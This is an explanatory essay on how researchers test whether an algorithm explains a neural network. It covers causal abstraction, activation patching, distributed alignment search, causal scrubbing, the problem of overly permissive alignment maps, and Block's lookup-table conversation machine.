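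### One interchange intervention in numbers

Researchers test an alignment with interchange interventions, also called activation patching. They run the network on one input, the base, and set an internal variable to the value it would have had on a different input, the source.

The base input is (1, 1, 0, 1). The first pair matches and the second does not, so the answer should be "no". The first hidden layer is (0, 0, 0, 1), which makes p = 0 and q = 1. The output is 0.01, which means "no". In the circuit, B₁ is 1, B₂ is 0 and C is 0.

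When the source is (1, 0, 0, 0), its first pair differs, so H₁ is 1 and H₂ is 0. Putting these two values into the base run and leaving the other two units unchanged makes the first hidden layer (1, 0, 0, 1). Then p and q are both 1, the sum before the last ReLU is −1.98, and the output is 0, which changes the network's answer to "yes".

In the circuit, the corresponding intervention sets B₁ to 0, its value on the source. B₂ is already 0, so the last gate receives two equal inputs and C becomes 1, which also means "yes". The first pair in each system's input still matches, but both systems now give the answer for an input in which neither pair matches.

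With 16 possible bases and 16 possible sources, there are 256 such tests for B₁ and 256 for B₂. Replacing both variables from separate sources adds 4,096 more. Running them all is unnecessary because the output depends on the first hidden layer only through p and q. After any interchange, p and q are each 0 or 1, and the four rows of the table cover every combination. The circuit is therefore a causal abstraction of the network under this alignment.

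That conclusion holds only for hidden values that some input produces. Suppose H₁ and H₂ are both set to 5 while the second pair matches. The two units are equal, so the rule for B₁ gives "same" and the circuit outputs "yes". But p is now 10 and the network's output is 0.1, which means "no". No binary input produces these hidden values, and Geiger, Harding and Icard restrict constructive abstraction to values that can occur.

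The inputs also need a stated range. If the objects were coded as larger numbers, the network would fail whenever the difference within one pair was more than 199 times the difference within the other. For example, with p = 200 and q = 1, the output is 0.01 and the answer is "no", although the objects differ in both pairs.

### Tables and full traces also pass

The 16-row lookup table is a causal abstraction of the network too. It has only input and output variables, so the only interventions to match are changes to the input, and the equation requires only that the table and the network give the same answers. For this reason, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues treat purely behavioural tests as a special case of their theory. At the other extreme, the network is an abstraction of itself under a map that leaves everything unchanged.

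Causal abstraction therefore tests whether a description is true of a system's causal structure, and both a table and a complete trace can be true. There is good reason to prefer the circuit to the table, because the circuit correctly predicts what happens when someone replaces H₁ and H₂, and the table makes no prediction about this. But the full network predicts even more, so causal abstraction also needs a concision requirement, as do Ayonrinde and Jaburi's four conditions.

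### A trained network needs a rotation

A handmade network is an easy case, because its builders put the two comparisons in separate units. In *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) trained a three-layer network on the task. The network represented each object as a list of random numbers, and it answered perfectly even for objects that had not appeared in training, which a table of the training examples could not have done.

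They then looked for groups of neurons that matched B₁ and B₂. They scored each candidate by interchange intervention accuracy, the share of interchange interventions after which the network and the circuit give the same answer. Guessing would score about 0.5. In the first hidden layer, the best pair of groups in a brute-force search scored only 0.60. However, the search tried only groups of neighbouring neurons, and it missed an assignment of neurons to variables that scored 0.73, which is still a poor match.

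The researchers found the match when they stopped requiring each variable to have its own neurons. Trained networks often spread a piece of information over many neurons, and each neuron contributes to several pieces. Rotating the hidden layer can separate these pieces. The rotation describes the same activations in new coordinates, each of which is a weighted sum of neurons.

Geiger, Wu and colleagues illustrate this with a tiny network that computes AND, answering "yes" only if both of its inputs are 1. Its two hidden units hold the input pair rotated by 20 degrees, so (0, 1) becomes (−0.34, 0.94) and (1, 1) becomes (0.60, 1.28). The network adds the two hidden values, subtracts 1.8, and answers "yes" if the result is positive.

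One hypothesis is that the first unit stores the first input and the second unit stores the second. If so, with (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source, replacing the first unit's value should change the answer to "yes". But 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8 is −0.26, so the answer remains "no". If we instead turn the coordinates back by 20 degrees before making the replacement, the first coordinate is exactly the first input, and replacing it gives (1, 1). After we turn the coordinates forward again, the sum is 0.60 + 1.28 − 1.8 = 0.08, and the answer is "yes". The network does implement the algorithm, but it stores each input across both units rather than in a single one.

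### How distributed alignment search works

In a trained network, nobody knows the right rotation in advance, and a layer with 16 neurons has far more possible rotations than a layer with two. Distributed alignment search finds a rotation by gradient descent, the method of small successive corrections also used to train networks. The search adjusts only the rotation and keeps the network and the circuit fixed.

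1. Researchers choose a layer and decide how many rotated coordinates to assign to B₁ and how many to B₂.

2. They pick a base input and a source input for each variable, run the network on all of them, and rotate the resulting activations.

3. They replace the base's B₁ coordinates with those from the first source and its B₂ coordinates with those from the second, and keep the rest.

4. They rotate the result back and let the network finish its computation.

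5. They make the matching interchange in the circuit and compare the answers. The size of the disagreement determines how to adjust the rotation, and the procedure repeats with new inputs.

For a network with 16 neurons per layer, the best rotation of the first hidden layer reached an accuracy of 1.00, meaning that every interchange changed the network's answer exactly as it changed the circuit's. No rotation of the second layer scored above 0.67, and scores in the third were close to chance. One would expect these results if, as in the handmade network, the separate comparisons were available early and the network combined them later.

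Geiger, Wu and colleagues also tested rival models. One had a single intermediate variable, for the identity of the first object, and made every comparison in the last step. It scored between 0.49 and 0.52 in the first layer. In the handmade network, the same hypothesis about H₁ and H₂ would score exactly 0.5, because the answers agree only when the base and the source have the same second object.

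Another model, with B₁ but no B₂, scored up to 0.99. This is consistent with the full circuit being correct, since dropping B₂ from a correct abstraction leaves a correct but less detailed one.

These scores are the best of three attempts and come from the same data used to fit the rotation, so a flexible search might have found a match that was not really there. To check for this, Geiger, Wu and colleagues applied the method to networks with random weights, which answered at chance. The search could not raise the accuracy in small random networks, but it could when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16 input numbers. The check supports the result for the small trained network, but a high score is weaker evidence in a very large one.

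### Relations and stored objects

Even a perfect score does not establish where a network compares its inputs. Suppose a network first copied its four inputs into a spare layer and compared them later. B₁ could then correspond to the copies of the first two inputs, with the value 1 if they are equal. Replacing both copies with those from a source would change the answer exactly as the circuit predicts, even though the network would not yet have compared anything at that layer.

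Geiger, Wu and colleagues therefore ran a second search inside the coordinates they had assigned to B₁, this time for a part that held only the identity of the first object. Accuracy stayed at chance, 0.50 or 0.51. They conclude that the network had already computed whether the pair matched and was not just storing the two objects for later.

The same check gave a different result for BERT, a language model that they had trained further to judge whether one sentence follows from another that differs in one word. "A man is talking to someone in a taxi" entails the same sentence with "car", but if both sentences contain "not", the "car" sentence entails the "taxi" sentence. The proposed algorithm has one variable for whether the word in the first sentence entails its replacement in the second, and another for whether there is a negation. The search found a perfect match in the ninth of BERT's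 twelve layers.

Within the coordinates for entailment, however, they could separate out the identity of a word with an accuracy of 0.97 or 0.98. The coordinates had seemed to record the relation, but they recorded the two words. Since the two words determine the relation, replacing them together has the same effect as replacing the relation. The algorithm with an entailment variable is still a correct abstraction of BERT, but at that layer the model may not yet have compared the words.

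### Abstractions that almost fit

Most networks trained on realistic tasks will not match a simple algorithm perfectly. Millière and Buckner describe research on large language models as aiming at approximate causal abstraction, which allows some mismatch. To measure the mismatch, researchers have to choose how to compare two results, which interventions to try and how often, and how to summarise the comparisons in one number.

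Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues give an example from arithmetic. One model adds whole numbers, and a simpler model adds only the tens. For 17 + 25, the first gives 42, which rounds down to 40, and the second gives 10 + 20 = 30. The two disagree by 10 whenever the last digits produce a carry, which happens 45 per cent of the time, so the average error is 4.5. Someone interested in the worst case would instead report an error of 10. Interchange intervention accuracy is also an average, with each comparison scored 1 if the answers agree and 0 if they do not.

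An average can be high even if the algorithm fails on the few inputs that matter most. We also have to decide what to do about the exceptions. Geiger, Harding and Icard imagine a network that fits the XNOR circuit except that it treats one pair of different objects as the same. A modified circuit with a special rule for that pair would fit perfectly. But the original circuit may be the better explanation, because it is simpler and lets us say that the network has made a mistake about these two objects.

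If accuracy were the only aim, researchers would add a special rule for every mistake until the explanation became a lookup table. Unlike a two-part code, causal abstraction does not penalize these extra rules, so researchers have to decide separately when to stop adding them.

### Causal scrubbing

*Causal Scrubbing* (2022), from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes a second intervention test. Interchange interventions usually check whether a replacement changes the answer in the predicted way. Causal scrubbing makes only replacements that should not affect performance if the hypothesis is true, and checks that it stays the same.

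A hypothesis for causal scrubbing consists of the network written as a graph of computing steps, a simpler graph that interprets it, and a list of which steps in the network correspond to which steps in the interpretation. Unlike an alignment map, the list does not specify how to translate values. The procedure starts with a random reference input and works backwards from the output. For each part that is important under the hypothesis, it randomly draws another input on which the interpretation gives that part the same value, and uses the activation from that input. It repeats this for the steps further back. For parts that are unimportant under the hypothesis, it uses activations from a random input.

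Suppose the XNOR circuit is the hypothesis for the handmade network and the reference input is (1, 1, 0, 1). For H₁ and H₂, the procedure may use any of the eight inputs whose first pair matches. One of these, (0, 0, 1, 1), gives H₁ and H₂ the values (0, 0). For H₃ and H₄, it may use any of the eight inputs whose second pair differs. One of these, (0, 1, 1, 0), gives H₃ and H₄ the values (1, 0). The first hidden layer becomes (0, 0, 1, 0), the output is 0.01, and the answer is still "no".

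Suppose someone falsely claims that H₁ and H₂ depend only on the first object. The procedure may then take their values from any input that begins with 1. In half of these inputs, the two objects in the first pair differ, so accuracy falls from 100 to 50 per cent.

Redwood Research measures the average of a quantity such as the network's loss (a score for how bad its predictions are) before and after the replacements. If the hypothesis is reasonably accurate, the two averages should be close. Redwood tried the method on induction heads in a small language model and on a small transformer that decides whether a string of brackets is balanced. Part of the hypothesis for the bracket model is that two attention heads check whether the string starts with an opening bracket and has equal numbers of both kinds, while a third checks that no closing bracket comes before its matching opening bracket.

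Researchers often test whether a part matters by setting its activations to zero. Redwood Research prefers to replace them with activations from other inputs, because zero may be a value they never take in normal use. Setting activations to zero can also mislead when zero is a normal value. In the handmade network, H₁ and H₂ are both zero when the first pair matches, so setting them to zero changes nothing for the eight inputs whose first pair matches. A researcher who tried only those inputs would wrongly conclude that the units do nothing.

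### How a wrong hypothesis can still pass

Redwood Research says that causal scrubbing cannot rule out every incorrect hypothesis. The method tests which inputs are interchangeable for a part of the network, and showing this is weaker than showing that the part represents a particular value.

Suppose someone claims that H₁ and H₂ record exactly which two objects are in the first pair. This is false, because both units are zero for (0, 0) and for (1, 1). But under this hypothesis, the procedure may replace the units' activations only with activations from inputs that have the same first pair. These are identical to the originals, so nothing changes and the hypothesis passes perfectly. The test is therefore easier to pass when a hypothesis includes distinctions that the units don't make.

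Interchange intervention accuracy doesn't detect this error either, because a model that stores both objects and compares them later gives the right answer after every interchange. The formal definition of causal abstraction is stricter than this score, which researchers use in practice. It excludes the hypothesis because no alignment map can translate the same hidden state, (0, 0), into two different pairs of objects.

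Comparing average loss can also miss errors in a hypothesis. Suppose a stray unit makes a network's answer wrong on one input in twenty, independently of everything else. If the hypothesis treats the unit as unimportant, the procedure can replace its activation with one from another input. The network then makes just as many mistakes, but on different inputs, so its average loss hardly changes. The hypothesis passes even though it cannot explain why the original network fails on particular inputs.

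A hypothesis that treats the whole network as a lookup table from inputs to answers also passes causal scrubbing. It specifies no internal parts to replace, so the loss stays exactly the same. Causal scrubbing can show that a detailed hypothesis is wrong, but it does not penalise a hypothesis for lacking detail. Redwood Research expects people to start with broad hypotheses that fit the behaviour and then make them more specific, checking the loss as they go.

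### Later findings and the choice of map

Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues show how to express causal scrubbing, activation patching and distributed alignment search in the language of causal abstraction. So the practical question is now which alignment maps to allow.

Much of the later work on language models allows only linear maps, such as rotations. According to Geiger, Harding and Icard, researchers have used them to look for variables in arithmetic, factual recall, game playing and many other tasks. This restriction can make researchers miss variables that are encoded non-linearly. Csordás and colleagues (2024) trained small networks to repeat sequences of symbols and found that the networks encoded each symbol's identity in a vector's direction and its position in the vector's length. No rotation separates the positions. A failed search may therefore mean either that the algorithm is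 absent or that the allowed maps are too simple to reveal it. Geiger, Harding and Icard knew of no such non-linear variable in a large pretrained language model.

More flexible searches have the opposite problem, because they can find a match that holds only for the inputs used in the search. One remedy is to test whether the match helps predict behaviour on new kinds of input. Huang and colleagues (2025), whose work Geiger, Harding and Icard discuss, did this with only linear maps. In one of their cases, a language model must output whether a price lies between two numbers, and the new inputs change the currency to Canadian dollars or Turkish lira. The variables they had located helped predict when the model would answer these correctly. This is better evidence than high accuracy on the original inputs, because the match could have failed to carry over.

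Geiger, Harding and Icard also give a small example of how much a permissive map can allow. They call any re-description that loses no information a translation, and they count a system as implementing an algorithm if the algorithm is a constructive abstraction of some allowed translation of the system. Translations include rotations and much stranger re-descriptions.

Their example has two internal variables, D₁ and D₂. D₁ records whether the first pair matches but has no effect on the answer. D₂ computes the final answer from all four inputs in one step, and the output copies it. The rule for D₂ could be a 16-row lookup table.

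We can define B₁ as D₁, and B₂ as 1 when D₁ and D₂ are equal and 0 otherwise. Described this way, the system has exactly the structure of the XNOR circuit. The interventions match too, although they are awkward. Setting B₁ to 1 requires setting D₁ to 1 and replacing the rule for D₂ with one that compares only the third and fourth inputs.

Many people would deny that this system compares the second pair and then compares the results. Geiger, Harding and Icard are inclined to say that it implements the circuit, but they do not think every implemented algorithm is a good explanation. With this translation, a lookup table and one idle variable are enough to implement a three-gate algorithm. With no limits on the map, nearly any algorithm can be matched to a network that gives the right answers.

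## When almost any algorithm can be matched to a network

Philosophers were arguing about overly permissive mappings between programs and physical objects long before anyone searched a neural network for an algorithm. In 1988 Hilary Putnam claimed that an ordinary object such as a rock implements every program of a certain simple kind. In 1992 John Searle claimed that the wall behind him was running WordStar, a word processor. Both were attacking the idea that having a mind means running the right program. If rocks and walls run every program, we learn nothing about a brain from the fact that it runs one.

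### Labels for a rock

The argument assumes only that we can label physical states however we like. Suppose a program alternates between two states, "on" and "off". A rock changes slightly all the time, so at four successive moments it is in four different physical states, r₁ to r₄. If we label r₁ and r₃ "on" and r₂ and r₄ "off", the rock goes through the same sequence as the program. We can match a longer program in the same way by labelling more of the rock's states.

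David Chalmers replied in 1996 that an implementation must also have the right causal structure. He described computations as combinatorial-state automata, machines whose state is a list of values rather than a single label. The XNOR circuit for comparing two pairs of objects has seven variables, so its state is a list of seven values. To implement it, a system needs a separate part for each value, and the parts must affect one another as the circuit's rules require, even in situations that never arise. Someone who says that a rock implements the circuit has to identify parts for B₁ and C such that changing the first would change the second, and labeling the rock's states doesn't create that causal connection.

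Causal abstraction is a precise version of the same demand, and it looks strict enough to rule out the claim that a rock implements an algorithm. But researchers usually re-describe a trained network's layers in new coordinates before looking for the algorithm's parts. Geiger, Harding and Icard point out that this step again allows almost any algorithm to be matched to the network.

### A theorem about unrestricted maps

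Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that a network that solves a task can be matched to any algorithm for the task if there are no limits on the alignment map. The map may re-describe each layer in any way that loses no information. It then assigns the new coordinates to the algorithm's variables. The interventions are interchanges, which give a variable only values that it takes on some input or after another interchange. The theorem has five assumptions:

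1. The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as texts and digital images can.
2. No layer loses information, so two different inputs never produce the same activations.
3. From every layer, the rest of the network can still produce each possible answer, given suitable activations.
4. The network has enough neurons, in the right order, for each of the algorithm's variables to have its own, with at least one left over in every layer.
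5. The network solves the task.

The handmade network for comparing pairs shows why the second assumption matters. With binary inputs, an algorithm that compares the first object with the third and the second with the fourth gives the same 16 answers as the XNOR circuit. But this algorithm can't be matched to the handmade network. The inputs (0, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1) both set the whole first hidden layer to zero. The first and third objects match only in the first case, so no map can recover from that layer whether they match.

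Most networks probably lack this protection. Sutter and colleagues proved that a transformer with random weights almost certainly keeps all the information about its input, if we ignore rounding. In the small trained networks they examined, they found no two inputs with the same activations.

### How the proof works

Suppose a network solves the pairs task for the 16 binary inputs, and its hidden layer keeps all 16 distinguishable. We want to match this network to an algorithm with one intermediate variable, B₁, which records whether the first pair matches.

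First, we choose new coordinates so that each coordinate has a different value for each of the 16 inputs. Any single coordinate is then enough to identify the whole input and work out whether the first pair matches. So B₁, or any other variable we might have wanted, can correspond to one coordinate.

An interchange intervention replaces the B₁ coordinate of a base input with that of a different source input, which gives a combination that no input produces. There are 16 × 15 = 240 such combinations, and the map has to turn each one back into activations before the network can continue. We are free to choose these activations, so we work out what the algorithm would answer after the interchange and pick unused activations from which the network gives that answer. Because activations are real-valued, infinitely many are suitable, and there are enough for all 240 combinations.

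The algorithm now predicts the result of every interchange, but only because we put the answers into the map. A lookup table for the task has 16 rows, while this map has 240 prepared answers to support an algorithm with one intermediate variable.

### Training more powerful maps

The theorem shows that a suitable map exists but not that anyone can find it, so Sutter and colleagues trained maps of increasing power. The simplest gives each variable its own neurons, and the next allows rotations, as distributed alignment search does. The most powerful is a neural network whose steps can be reversed, and adding layers makes it more powerful.

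The first experiment used the pairs task and a three-layer network like the one Geiger, Wu and colleagues had studied. With rotations, the network again matched the XNOR circuit well in the early layers and much less well in the third. With a ten-layer reversible map, the match was nearly perfect in every layer. This removed the difference between layers, which had been the evidence that the network compares the pairs early. The most powerful maps also reached an interchange intervention accuracy of over 80 per cent on an untrained network with random weights.

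Their second task was to complete sentences such as "Juana and Kristi found a mango, and Kristi gave it to". The right answer is the person receiving the object, here Juana. The proposed algorithm has one variable, which records whether the names in the completed sentence follow the order ABAB or ABBA. They tested it on Pythia, a family of language models, in versions with 31 million to 410 million weights. Only the versions with 160 million and 410 million weights learned the task, but the non-linear maps reached 100 per cent on untrained models of every size.

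The largest model began to solve the task after about 3,000 training steps. An eight-layer map already matched the model almost perfectly before training. Maps with one or two layers did so only later, and rotations came close only after training finished.

These results go beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network solves the task. They also reveal a weakness in interchange intervention accuracy, which counts only the answers after a replacement, when the map can supply them. A genuine causal abstraction also requires the network and the algorithm to agree without any intervention, and an untrained network fails this requirement.

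Training a map did not always succeed. For the algorithm that stores the identity of the first object, accuracy stayed at about 50 per cent with every kind of map. Sutter and colleagues suspect that their reversible networks were too small, because the object's identity still seemed to be present in the activations. In another experiment, a map trained on sentences with one set of names had low accuracy on sentences with different names. In the main experiments, maps were hard to find for only one of the four algorithms, although Geiger, Harding and Icard read the study as showing that such maps are strikingly hard to find.

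### Thousands of explanations for one small network

Rival explanations can also arise without powerful maps. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, used ordinary tests on networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each that computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. They tried the two strategies that researchers use on larger models.

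One strategy starts by looking for a circuit, a part of the network that produces the behaviour on its own. Méloux and colleagues deleted neurons and connections in every possible combination and found 85 circuits that still computed XOR perfectly. They then interpreted each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate. A neuron that adds two binary inputs, for example, has the value 0, 1 or 2. If we count only 0 as "off", the neuron is an OR gate, and if we count only 2 as "on", it is an AND gate. They accepted an interpretation if its gates fitted together consistently from input to output. The 85 circuits had 45,543 such interpretations in total, an average of 535.8 each.

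The other strategy starts with an algorithm and looks for its variables in the network. XOR can be computed as "A or B, but not both", or as "A without B, or B without A". In total, 56 such formulas were short enough to fit into the network. Méloux and colleagues tested two formulas on every group of neurons. Both achieved perfect interchange intervention accuracy, with 159 different ways of assigning their variables to neurons.

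Larger networks had even more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number rose from 38 to 910,000 for the circuit-first search and from 8 to 3,700 for the algorithm-first search. Fewer than 2 per cent of the networks had exactly one valid assignment of an algorithm's variables, and none had exactly one interpreted circuit. Training a network to compute several gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to four gates. In a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

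The totals exaggerate the disagreement about algorithms, since the same algorithm in two places counts as two explanations. Some of the circuits may also be real duplicates, because a network with spare neurons can compute the same thing twice. But two different formulas fit the same network perfectly, without an elaborate map. Preferring the simplest explanation did not help much, because it still left more than one.

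### A system that looks up the answer

Geiger, Harding and Icard describe a small system, M\*, in which one variable, D₁, is idle and another, D₂, gets the answer in one step. M\* also satisfies the definition of implementation, but it seems to be a false match.

An intervention that sets the circuit's B₁ to either value must give D₂ a new rule as well as fix the value of D₁. The new rule compares the third and fourth inputs, so the researcher installs a comparison that M\* may never have made.

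Geiger, Harding and Icard also ask what in M\* could stand for "the two shapes are the same". In a trained network, a set of activations can do this, but in M\* they can only point to the operation a researcher would perform to set B₁. They accept the match as an implementation because the interventions give perfect control, and a researcher can change one of the circuit's variables without changing the others. But if a child solved the task as M\* does, they would hesitate to explain her success by saying that she compares each pair.

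### Allowing only linear maps

The most common response is to allow only rotations or other linear maps. This excludes M\*, because no weighted sum of D₁ and D₂ can compute whether they are equal. The restriction also fits the Pythia results, where the accuracy of linear maps rose roughly as the model's own performance did. Sutter and colleagues find this suggestive but say they cannot turn the intuition into a formal argument.

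The restriction makes researchers miss any variable that a network encodes non-linearly. The small networks of Csordás and colleagues, for example, stored positions in the lengths of vectors. The restriction also doesn't exclude every false match. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, imagine a language model that correctly writes "is" after a singular subject and "are" after a plural one. They add a neuron that records whether the subject is a man or a woman. The neuron has no outgoing connections, so it cannot affect the output.

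A rotation can make this neuron seem important, as an example with invented numbers shows. The extra neuron is −2 for "man" and 2 for "woman", and the model's number coordinate is −1 for singular and 1 for plural. A base sentence about one man gives (−2, −1), and a source sentence about one woman gives (2, −1). If we rotate the coordinates by 45 degrees, one new coordinate is the sum of the two old values divided by √2. Replacing the base's value for this coordinate with the source's raises both old values by 2 and gives (0, 1). The number coordinate has changed from singular to plural, so the model writes "are", which makes it look as though the model chooses the verb by gender.

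In this simple case, a control would reveal the mistake. If both sentences are about one woman, the replacement changes nothing and the model still writes "is", although the gender rule predicts "are". *Parasite Features* reports that distributed alignment search also found such spurious variables in real language models, for grammatical agreement and for adding two-digit numbers. The maps were linear, though slightly more flexible than rotations.

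### Charging for the map

Another response is to allow any map but count its complexity as part of the explanation. The match with 240 prepared answers would then count as a worse explanation than the 16-row table. In the experiments with Pythia, the untrained model needed a much more powerful map than the trained one, which suggests that the map's complexity is informative. Researchers could report the simplest map that works instead of asking only whether one exists.

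It is hard to decide how much extra complexity a gain in accuracy justifies, and Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to do so. Researchers had the same argument over probes, small classifiers trained to read a property off a network's activations, because a powerful probe can memorise the answers instead of finding them in the network. They proposed several remedies, including one based on description length, but never agreed on which to use.

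Penalizing complexity can also wrongly count against a network that does use a complicated encoding. The penalty hardly affects M\*, because its states can be translated with a single XNOR gate.

### Requiring natural representations

M\* and the language model with the extra neuron share a defect, which is that each contains a variable carrying information the system doesn't use. Geiger, Harding and Icard discuss three conditions for saying that part of a system represents something. The part must carry information about it, the system must use that information to perform the task, and it must be possible for the part to be wrong. D₁ and the extra neuron meet the first condition but not the second.

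Other philosophers would exclude strange maps by requiring the parts to be natural in some deeper sense. Either way, a match between two causal models is not enough. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) notes that even exact agreement between two models under corresponding interventions does not by itself show where the detailed model represents each variable of the simpler one. Someone has to specify those locations separately.

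This requirement agrees best with most people's judgement of M\*, but it is hard to turn into a test. Interchange interventions were supposed to show that a network uses a piece of information, but they give the wrong result in the gender example. *Parasite Features* proposes testing instead whether the direction that carries the information and the direction that changes the output work independently when the network runs normally, but concedes that this is not easy to define. Anyone who rejects the match to M\* also needs a further account of what makes a part natural, because there is nothing wrong with the match if explaining something only means saying what would happen under interventions, as Woodward's followers hold.

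### Comparing sets of implementations

*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* avoids choosing among rival explanations of one network. It examines whether two networks work in the same way, without specifying what that way is. Its principle is that two interpretations are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other.

Researchers make variants of a network by changing components that do not matter for the task. They then measure how well a linear map can convert one network's activations into another's. If a variant is no more similar to its original than to a second network, the original and the second network probably share an algorithm. The score ranges from 0, when the comparison always distinguishes the two networks, to 1, when it cannot distinguish them.

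They tested the score on transformers they had programmed to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of the six programs sort the list first, and the other two rely on counting. They compared 100 variants of each program. The score was high between variants of the same program and averaged 0.43 among the sorting programs, but only 0.01 between sorting and counting programs. On the task of working out who received the mango, the score averaged 0.13 between Pythia and GPT-2 models, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families. This agrees with earlier studies, which found that the two families use different circuits.

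The method is useful if researchers have already explained a small model and want to know whether the explanation also applies to a large one, but it can't supply the first explanation. For the language models, it also relied on earlier work to identify the components that did not matter. Whether a network implements an interpretation still depends on which alignment maps are allowed. If all maps are allowed, Sutter and colleagues' theorem implies that the sets of implementations are so large that comparing them is uninformative.

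### Accepting several explanations

Perhaps a single explanation is unnecessary. Méloux and colleagues mention classical mechanics, which has Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations that describe the world in different terms but make identical predictions. Physicists use whichever is convenient.

Méloux and colleagues apply the same idea to a dispute about distributed alignment search. Makelov and colleagues objected that an intervention can work through a pathway that is dormant when the network runs normally, so the resulting explanation misdescribes the mechanism. Wu and colleagues replied, among other things, that such an explanation still lets researchers predict and control the network. Méloux and colleagues think the dispute is resolved once people state what they want the explanation for.

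This policy is sensible if prediction and control are all anyone wants, but the comparison with mechanics overstates the case for it. The two formulations of mechanics agree about every experiment, whereas two explanations of a network may agree on every test so far and disagree about the next one, such as the effect of damaging a particular neuron. Anyone who has to act on that prediction still has to choose between the explanations.

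### Predicting new inputs

Geiger, Harding and Icard themselves reply that an ordinary trained network does implement a vast number of algorithms, but that not all of them explain what it does. Their test is whether an algorithm helps to predict the network's behaviour on new inputs.

Suppose a child can compare a pair of shapes with a pair of faces. If she does this by comparing the items within each pair and then comparing the results, she should also be able to compare a pair of shapes with a pair of arrows, provided she can tell an up arrow from a down arrow. If she instead relies on a table of cases she has already met, as M\* does, there is no reason to expect this. Similarly, a map fitted to particular activations is unlikely to give the right value for a new kind of input unless it follows the way the network sorts its inputs.

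The experiment with new names supports this view, since the map that had matched the algorithm failed on names it had not been trained on. But the new inputs have to differ enough from the training data. Sutter and colleagues' maps did well on unseen examples of the same kind, so testing on held-out examples alone would not have revealed the problem.

On this view, the word "implements" conveys very little, and someone has to decide which new inputs matter. The view also helps least when the behaviour is completely specified. Geiger, Harding and Icard admit that, for one system at one time with a fixed list of inputs and outputs, it is hard to see what more we could demand than a causal match. The XOR network comes close to this case because it has only four binary inputs, with no others to predict, so the test gives no reason to prefer any one of the 45,543 interpreted circuits.

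## A machine that answers from a lookup table

*Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), by the philosopher Ned Block, describes a machine that holds an hour-long conversation by looking up every reply in a list. Block used it to argue that a system can behave exactly like an intelligent being without being intelligent. The example is also useful for thinking about mechanistic explanation, because a lookup table correctly explains how this machine works but would be a false explanation of how a person gave the same replies.

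### Block's machine

In the Turing test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, and the machine passes if the judge can't tell which is which. Judges can be gullible, and a machine might pass by luck. Block therefore attacks a stronger version of the idea behind the test, in which intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly to any sequence of remarks.

Block's machine can reply sensibly to whatever a judge types for an hour. Its programmers list every conversation that could be typed in an hour in which one party's contributions make sense. The judge types a sentence, A. The machine finds all the conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. When the judge replies with C, the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C, and types the fourth sentence of one of them. A smaller version replaces the list with a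 tree that has one reply to each remark and a branch for everything the judge might say next. To keep the replies consistent, the programmers might write down what Block's Aunt Bertha would say.

Block thinks that such a machine has "the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers thought of every clever remark it makes. He compares it to someone who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. He concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing that produces it. He does not require the processing to be human, and would count Martians who think very differently as intelligent. He thinks the machine's processing is too simple, though he admits he can't say exactly what is missing.

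Someone who disagrees about the machine's intelligence can still accept that it and Aunt Bertha produce the same replies in different ways. We can explain one of the machine's replies by following a branch of the tree, but to explain one of hers we would have to describe what she remembers, how she understood the question and how she chose her words. A complete record of remarks and replies would be the same for both, so we can't use it to decide which explanation is right.

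### How large the table would be

If the judge's questions total 100 words, each from a vocabulary of 10,000, there are 10,000¹⁰⁰, or 10⁴⁰⁰, possible sequences. Most are nonsense, but the table needs replies to those too, because Aunt Bertha would react to them somehow.

Block estimates that a table covering an hour of conversation would need 10¹⁵⁰⁰ strings. He supposes that there are 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences of 20 words, a figure he calls arbitrary, and that an hour has room for 100 of them. In *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, the computer scientist Drew McDermott (2013) lets the judge type up to 500 characters at a time. Assuming a dictionary of 10,000 words, a few invented words and some punctuation, he estimates about 3.3 × 10³⁶⁷ possible inputs for a single turn. He puts the whole tree, with about 50 exchanges, at 10¹⁷⁵⁰⁰ nodes, although 10³⁶⁷ raised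 to the 50th power is 10¹⁸³⁵⁰.

The numbers are smaller if we count only the English that people are likely to produce. A free choice among 10,000 words carries 13.3 bits of information, but ordinary English is so predictable that a word carries only about five. At that rate 100 words carry about 500 bits, so there are about 2⁵⁰⁰, or 3 × 10¹⁵⁰, likely sequences, which is still too many for any computer to store a reply to each.

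Block is attacking a claim about what intelligence is, so his machine only has to be logically possible, even if its table is too large for anyone to build. He adds that matter might be infinitely divisible in some part of the universe, in which case a tape of any length could fit inside a head. This defends his argument about the concept of intelligence, but it doesn't help someone examining an actual system determine whether it is a lookup table.

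### Ruling out that a system is a table

Stuart Shieber's *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (2007) accepts that Block's machine is logically possible but argues that no system of physically possible size could pass the test by looking up its answers. The argument uses the idea of an interactive proof from computer science, in which someone who can't check a claim directly asks randomly chosen questions, and each correct answer reduces the chance that the claim is false.

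The first step is to generalize from the conversations a judge tries to the ones the judge never tries. We can say that a system has a general capacity for conversation if it would reply sensibly in at least half of all possible conversations. A judge picks k of these at random. If the system lacks the general capacity, the probability that it replies sensibly in more than three quarters of the tests is less than e^(−k/16). This bound is about 1 in 500 for 100 tests and about 1 in 10²⁷ for 1,000.

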